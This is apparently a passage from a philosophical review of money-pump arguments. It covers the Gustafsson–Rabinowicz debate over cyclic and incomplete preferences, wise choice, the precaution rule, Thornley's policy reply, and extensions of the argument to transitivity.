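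Rabinowicz later gave money-pump arguments a more positive role. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) and again in 2014, he argued that an exploiter can succeed against someone competent in logic and mathematics only if that person decides issue by issue. If she decided on all the offers together, she would see that refusing them all was better than paying to get A back. But people often find it hard to settle future choices in advance. The arguments therefore support a conditional recommendation that people who are going to decide issue by issue should not have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks rationality rules out these preferences however a person makes her decisions.

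### Wise choice

McClennen's resolute chooser can avoid the loss by sticking to a plan. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both deny that rationality requires this. Rabinowicz thinks people can be rational without the necessary self-control. Gustafsson thinks resoluteness is either irrational in itself or no help in defending cyclic preferences.

Rabinowicz's alternative is *wise choice*. A wise chooser picks the best of the plans she would carry out if she adopted them. Like a sophisticated chooser, she predicts her own behaviour, but she allows that adopting a plan may affect what she does later. Rabinowicz explained in 1995 that this requires giving up the assumptions that her later preferences are independent of her plans and that a series of choices is equivalent to one choice of a whole plan. He returned to the subject in a 2020 handbook chapter, *Between Sophistication and Resolution – Wise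 Choice*.

The proposal is older than the Upfront Money Pump, but we can work out what it implies for that case. Suppose the agent chooses from a cycle by the lenient rule, which excludes A⁻ only while she can still get A.

| Her self-control | What she can get from plans she would carry out | What she may choose |
|---|---|---|
| She can stick to a plan at nodes 2 and 3 | A, A⁻, B or C | A, B or C |
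| She can stick to a plan at node 2 but not at node 3 | A⁻, B or C | A⁻, B or C |
| She cannot stick to a plan at either node | A⁻ or B | A⁻ |

An agent with full self-control can plan to refuse every offer and keep A. If she has none, she knows she would take B at node 2, so she pays for A⁻. Partial self-control may not be enough. If she can turn down B at node 2 but not C at node 3, she cannot keep A, and the lenient rule no longer excludes A⁻.

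On Rabinowicz's view, whether the agent pays can depend on her self-control, and a lack of self-control is not irrational. Gustafsson would answer that she shouldn't need self-control to avoid paying. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, her preferences are irrational for anyone to have if they would force a less disciplined person to pay for something that person could have kept.

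### Gustafsson's objections to resoluteness

Gustafsson examines several ways in which an agent might stick to the plan of keeping A. One is to act against her preferences, keeping A at node 3 although she prefers C, all things considered. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already take into account everything she cares about. Keeping A also conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, since her earlier plan makes no difference to what she can still reach. She might reply that adopting the plan was better than not adopting it, but that comparison no longer matters at node 3, because she can now get C, which she prefers to A.

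The agent might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she prefers A to C. This is consistent with Decision-Tree Separability and keeps the exploiter from getting her money. But Gustafsson argues that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid paying, the money-pump argument against those preferences has succeeded.

Alternatively, she may care about how she arrives at an outcome. At node 3 she might prefer C to A, yet would rather keep A and stick to her plan than take C and abandon the plan. Gustafsson thinks that once her reasons for a plan are gone, having decided on it gives her no reason to stick to it. He also thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about not paying for something she could once have had for free. By the time she reaches the last offer in the Standard Money Pump, for example, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

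The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child without a toss. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give it to her, although she was indifferent between the children beforehand. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. He holds that outcomes should count as different only if someone can be rational without being indifferent between them.

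Appealing to sunk costs is harder in the Upfront Money Pump, because the agent still has A when she receives the first offer. Gustafsson answers that she can predict she will not keep A, so she should regard its loss as a cost that will be sunk. But if she should already treat A as lost, it is less clear why paying for A⁻ shows that she is irrational. Gustafsson has to answer that her own preferences prevent her from keeping A, but Rabinowicz denies that this is enough to make them irrational.

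### Whether adopting a plan changes the problem

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree about whether an agent who adopts a plan still faces the original decision problem. Gustafsson considers plans that bind the agent or change her preferences. If she can adopt such a plan, she can refuse the first offer with or without adopting the plan. He says that a decision tree should show all her choices, so it must include adopting the plan as a separate option. He compares this to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied. The original problem does not include the option of adopting the plan, so that option cannot help her there. Even if we add it, we can make it so costly that she rationally rejects it, and she will then pay for A⁻ as before.

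Rabinowicz had considered the objection about an extra option in 2000 and rejected it. He said it would be correct if choosing a plan and following it were a single decision. But "a resolute agent is not a robot", and she must make a new decision at every step, where she can still depart from the plan, so he concluded that her decision problem has not changed. He repeated in 2014 that a resolute agent can deviate.

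Gustafsson is right about plans that make it impossible to deviate, and Rabinowicz need not disagree, since his resolute agent can always deviate. They conflict over plans that change her preferences. If a decision tree shows only whether she accepts or refuses each offer, adopting such a plan does not change the tree. If the tree must include every choice she can make, it must also include adopting the plan. Gustafsson's point about costs favours the fuller tree, because refusing an offer and paying to change one's preferences are clearly different acts. But Rabinowicz could accept this and keep his main claim that an agent who cannot control her later choices, or for whom doing so would cost too much, may pay for A⁻ and still be rational.

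## Extending the argument to completeness and transitivity

The agents in the money pumps so far could rank every pair of options that mattered. But someone who can have either an apple or an orange might find them too different to compare. She doesn't prefer one to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them either. *Completeness*, the first axiom of expected utility theory in Gustafsson's list, requires that for any two options X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y (X ≿ Y) or Y at least as much as X (Y ≿ X). If both hold, she is indifferent (X ∼ Y). If neither holds, she has a *preferential gap* (X ∥ Y).

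Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A person can therefore have complete preferences without having compared every possible pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers. Her preferences are incomplete only if, after comparing two options, she would still not rank either at least as high as the other.

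Gaps and indifference can be hard to tell apart in practice. If we relabelled all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps, she would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes the two by what happens when one option gets slightly worse. Someone indifferent between the apple and the orange would take the orange if the apple cost her a cent. Someone with a gap still couldn't rank them, because a cent does not settle whatever made the comparison hard.

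This is partly a matter of definition, since Gustafsson treats any gap that even the smallest souring would break as indifference. But he also makes a substantial assumption, which is that the insensitivity is symmetrical. If a small souring of the apple leaves the gap open, so does some small souring of the orange. With A for the apple and B for the orange, we then have

A ≻ A⁻ ∥ B ≻ B⁻ ∥ A ∥ B.

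### A pump that permits a loss

In the *Single-Souring Money Pump*, the agent starts with A, and the exploiter offers her B for it. If she refuses, she keeps A and the offers end. If she accepts, he offers her A⁻ for B.

At the second offer she has a gap between A⁻ and B, so neither choice is irrational. At the first offer she therefore cannot rule out that accepting would leave her with B, and she does not prefer A to B. So it may seem that she can accept both offers without choosing irrationally, even though she then pays for the A she started with.

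But nothing forces her to accept both. She might stop at B, in which case the exploiter has only swapped one fruit for another, perhaps to his own disadvantage. In a variant that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988, her first move leads to a choice either between A⁻ and B or between B⁻ and A. Either way, she may, but need not, pay for something she could have had for free. To show that gaps are irrational in the way that cycles are, Gustafsson needs a *forcing* pump, in which rationality requires her to go along with the exploiter at every step.

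### The precaution rule

Gustafsson's forcing pump depends on a rule about the simple pump. The rule, *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*, applies to an agent who can either have X now or go on to choose between X⁻ and Y. If she knows this and does not prefer Y to X⁻, she must take X. She must therefore keep the apple in the Single-Souring Money Pump.

The rule follows from several principles. The most important is *Rational Decomposition*, according to which an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's reason is that nobody can choose a whole sequence from outside time. If no requirement of rationality ruled out anything the agent did, believed or preferred at any moment, the irrationality of the sequence could never have guided her away from completing it.

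The derivation runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, and imagine that she trades A for B and then B for A⁻. She has knowingly paid for something she could have kept for free, so this sequence is irrational.
2. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two trades is irrational.
3. It isn't the second. By Decision-Tree Separability, only her attitude to A⁻ and B matters at that point, and she does not prefer B.
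4. So it is the first.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first trade is therefore irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

Gustafsson calls the principle in the last step *Future-Choice Independence*. It allows the rationality of a choice to depend on her predictions about her later choices, but not on the later choices themselves. He earlier held, in a note to *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), that the first trade is irrational if she goes on to take A⁻ and permissible if she keeps B. He gave this view up because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

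There is also a less formal argument for caution. Accepting the first trade cannot rationally lead her to anything she prefers to A, but it can lead her to something she likes less.

### The Precaution Money Pump

A cautious agent escapes the simple pump, but her caution makes a more elaborate one possible. Let A⁻⁻ be A soured twice, slightly enough that she still has a gap between A⁻⁻ and B. She starts with A and knows that the exploiter will make her up to four offers.

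| Node | Offer | If she accepts | If she turns it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ in exchange for A | She ends with A⁻ | She keeps A and goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ in exchange for A | She ends with A⁻⁻ | She keeps A and goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B in exchange for A | She ends with B | She keeps A and goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ in exchange for A | She ends with B⁻ | She ends with A |

At node 4 she has a gap between A and B⁻, so she might choose either. At node 3 she can take B now or go on to choose between A and B⁻. She does not prefer A to B⁻, so by the precaution rule she must take B.

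At node 2 she is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. She has a gap here too, and might choose either. At node 1 she can take A⁻ or go on to node 2. She does not prefer B to A⁻⁻, so the precaution rule applies again and she must take A⁻, paying to keep an apple she already had.

This pump is not BI-terminating, because she may rationally refuse at node 2 and go on. Gustafsson can still defend the result without assuming that she stays rational after an irrational choice. If she could reach all four nodes rationally, the precaution rule would forbid her to refuse B at node 3, so she could not reach node 4 rationally. If she could reach the first three rationally, she would take B at node 3, and the rule would forbid her to refuse A⁻ at node 1. In the remaining case, she can rationally reach node 2 but not node 3. She would then have to take A⁻⁻ at node 2, so refusing A⁻ at node 1 would get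 her something worse. Refusing A⁻ at node 1 is therefore irrational in every case.

This argument requires the reader to accept more than the argument against cycles did. Each step in the Upfront Money Pump used a strict preference between two outcomes, whereas two of the four steps here use the precaution rule. If the agent could count on herself to refuse B⁻ at node 4, she could turn down everything and keep A. Most of the objections are about why she may not count on that.

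### Rabinowicz's counter-example

One objection targets Rational Decomposition. It comes from Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*, a paper about how to analyse relations such as "better" and "incomparable in value" in terms of the attitudes that it is fitting to have. Suppose we represent someone with incomplete preferences by a set of complete rankings between which she is undecided. She prefers one option to another only if all the rankings agree. Let her set contain two:

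- B ≻ A ≻ A⁻
- A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B

Both rankings put A above A⁻, but the first puts B above both and the second puts B below both, so the agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, she may trade A for B, which the first ranking supports, and then B for A⁻, which the second supports. But neither ranking supports giving up A to end with A⁻. The sequence of trades is therefore irrational, even though neither trade is irrational by itself and nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences.

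Gustafsson answers that this treats the first trade in isolation, as a myopic chooser would. An agent with foresight would compare A with what she might end up with after the trade. Rabinowicz then suggested an amended version in which she is highly confident, though mistaken, that she would keep B. She now takes the future into account, and her first trade still looks reasonable. Gustafsson replies that the amended example doesn't affect his main argument for the principle, because the irrationality of the sequence still doesn't guide her away from completing it at any moment.

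This reply gives a reason to keep the principle only to someone who already thinks that every failure of rationality must occur at some particular moment. Others may take the example to show that it need not. A reader who agrees with Rabinowicz (2000) that rationality in action applies to single decisions could go further and deny that the sequence is irrational. The derivation would then fail at its first step, even if Rational Decomposition were true.

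### Sticking to a plan when nothing speaks against it

A second challenge comes from the idea, in Rabinowicz's 1995 paper on wise choice, that an agent who has adopted a plan follows it unless she prefers to do something else. Gustafsson calls this the *Conservative Approach*. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, an agent who follows this approach never has to act against her preferences.

If rationality required this of her, the Precaution Money Pump would not work. If she plans to refuse every offer, she will keep A at node 4, because she does not prefer B⁻ to A. She can foresee this from the start, so she has no reason to pay for A⁻ at node 1. The same policy would not protect someone with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump, because she prefers C to A at the last offer and so has a reason to abandon the plan.

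Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz meant the policy as a requirement. In the Swedish article on the independence axiom, which draws on the same 1995 paper, Rabinowicz presents it as an assumption about what the agent can be expected to do. He says that if we think she might deviate, we can drop the assumption and let her treat the available moves as equally likely. He does not call deviation irrational, and he is discussing equally good moves, not gaps. So the text favours the weaker reading, on which an agent may expect herself to stick to her plan but does nothing wrong if she departs from it.

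Against the stronger reading, Gustafsson argues that an agent at node 4 has no reason to prefer her old plan. When she adopted it, she had a reason not to plan on B⁻, because she could plan on B instead and get something better. By node 4 she can no longer get B, so that reason is gone.

The weaker reading leads to a separate objection. Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz both discussed agents who follow a settled rule when they prefer neither option. If such an agent is certain that she would keep B at the second offer of the Single-Souring Money Pump, why should she guard against choosing A⁻?

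Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about her beliefs, so it applies to her as well. He suspects that people resist because they think it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule, a view that conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. But one can share the worry without thinking that breaking the rule would be irrational. The first step of the derivation implies that the two trades are irrational even if she had excellent evidence that she would make only one of them. If she then surprises herself by taking A⁻, we could say that her prediction was reasonable but false. This is the agent in Rabinowicz's amended example, so the two objections concern the same case, the one in which the precaution rule is hardest to believe.

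### A reply that lets the past count

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument for completeness more directly. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions. He holds that one of these assumptions is "both crucial to money-pump arguments and likely false". He suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down.

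In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy forbids the agent to take A⁻⁻ at node 2 if she has turned down A⁻ at node 1. At node 3 she may take B or refuse it. If she refuses, the policy forbids B⁻ at node 4, so she keeps A. Refusing the first offer therefore gets her A or B. She prefers A to A⁻ and does not prefer A⁻ to B, so caution is now a reason to refuse A⁻.

The policy makes her choices depend on options that she can no longer get, and Gustafsson would say that she is honouring sunk costs. At node 4, for instance, she has to refuse B⁻ only because she once refused B. Whether this matters depends on what the argument is meant to show. Thornley notes that people outside AI safety usually want to know what rationality requires, whereas people in that field often want to know how sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave. An agent built to follow the policy would avoid the loss,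 whether or not it is rational. Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, and on that question the dispute is again over Decision-Tree Separability.

### From cycles to transitivity

*Transitivity* requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. People can violate it without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker with the sugar lumps now cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, because she cannot taste the difference, but she prefers three to one.

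With three options, Gustafsson has four kinds of violation to deal with.

| Preferences | How he rules them out | Does this need completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | The Upfront Money Pump | No |
| A ≿ B ≿ C ∥ A | The argument for completeness | Yes |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A | Conversion into a cycle | No |
| A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A | Conversion into a cycle | No |

The Upfront Money Pump does not work directly on the last two, because it relies on the agent's preferring C to A at the final offer. But a small cost can turn indifference into preference. Take A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A. Since she prefers A to B, there is a souring A⁻ that she still prefers to B. She is indifferent between C and A, so she presumably prefers C to A⁻. That gives

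B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B,

which is a cycle, and the exploiter can use it as before.

The coffee drinker's preferences have the fourth pattern, with three lumps as A, one lump as B and two lumps as C. Deriving a cycle from them takes two sourings. She prefers a slightly worse version of three lumps (A⁻) to one lump, and she prefers two lumps to A⁻. So there is a souring of two lumps, C⁻, that she still prefers to A⁻. Because she is indifferent between one lump and two, she prefers one lump to C⁻. Her preferences therefore form the cycle B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.

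Gustafsson admits a difficulty with this method. It assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, she prefers either of them to a souring of the other, which is a special case of transitivity. Suppose someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, but prefers the free trip to Boston to the one that costs $1. Anyone who finds these preferences reasonable will not accept the assumption. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference is insensitive to souring in the same way as a gap, so a version of the Precaution Money Pump works against it. But then the argument depends on the precaution rule after all, which is disputed.

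The example also shows how hard it is to infer a gap from the fact that a small change makes no difference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify the exact rationality conditions under which such an inference reveals incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal a problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete. This is compatible with Gustafsson's argument, since the agent in his money pump always has a choice that is not irrational, and he objects to the outcome of her rational choices.

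The other way to derive a cycle uses gambles to avoid the disputed assumption. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be events with positive probability, exactly one of which will happen.

| Gamble | If E₁ happens | If E₂ happens | If E₃ happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

Both remaining kinds of violation have the form A ≻ B ≿ C ≿ A. So G₁ gives her something better than G₂ if E₁ happens, and something she likes at least as much if E₂ or E₃ happens. By a dominance principle, she should prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, she should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, so these preferences form a cycle. The Austin and Boston trips are not a counter-example to the dominance principle, so relying on it does not beg the question in the way that the souring method does.

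In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) called an earlier version of this proposal the most interesting attempt to date to cover intransitive preferences that are not cyclic. The exploiter must still be able to offer her these gambles in the pattern of the Upfront Money Pump, and Gustafsson lists this among his assumptions.

A reader who rejects the argument for completeness can still accept much of this, because Gustafsson can use either method to defend what he calls *Strong Acyclicity* without assuming completeness. On this principle, if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. She may still have a preferential gap between X₁ and Xₙ, which only the argument for completeness rules out. Gustafsson's arguments for the two remaining axioms, independence and continuity, assume both completeness and transitivity.
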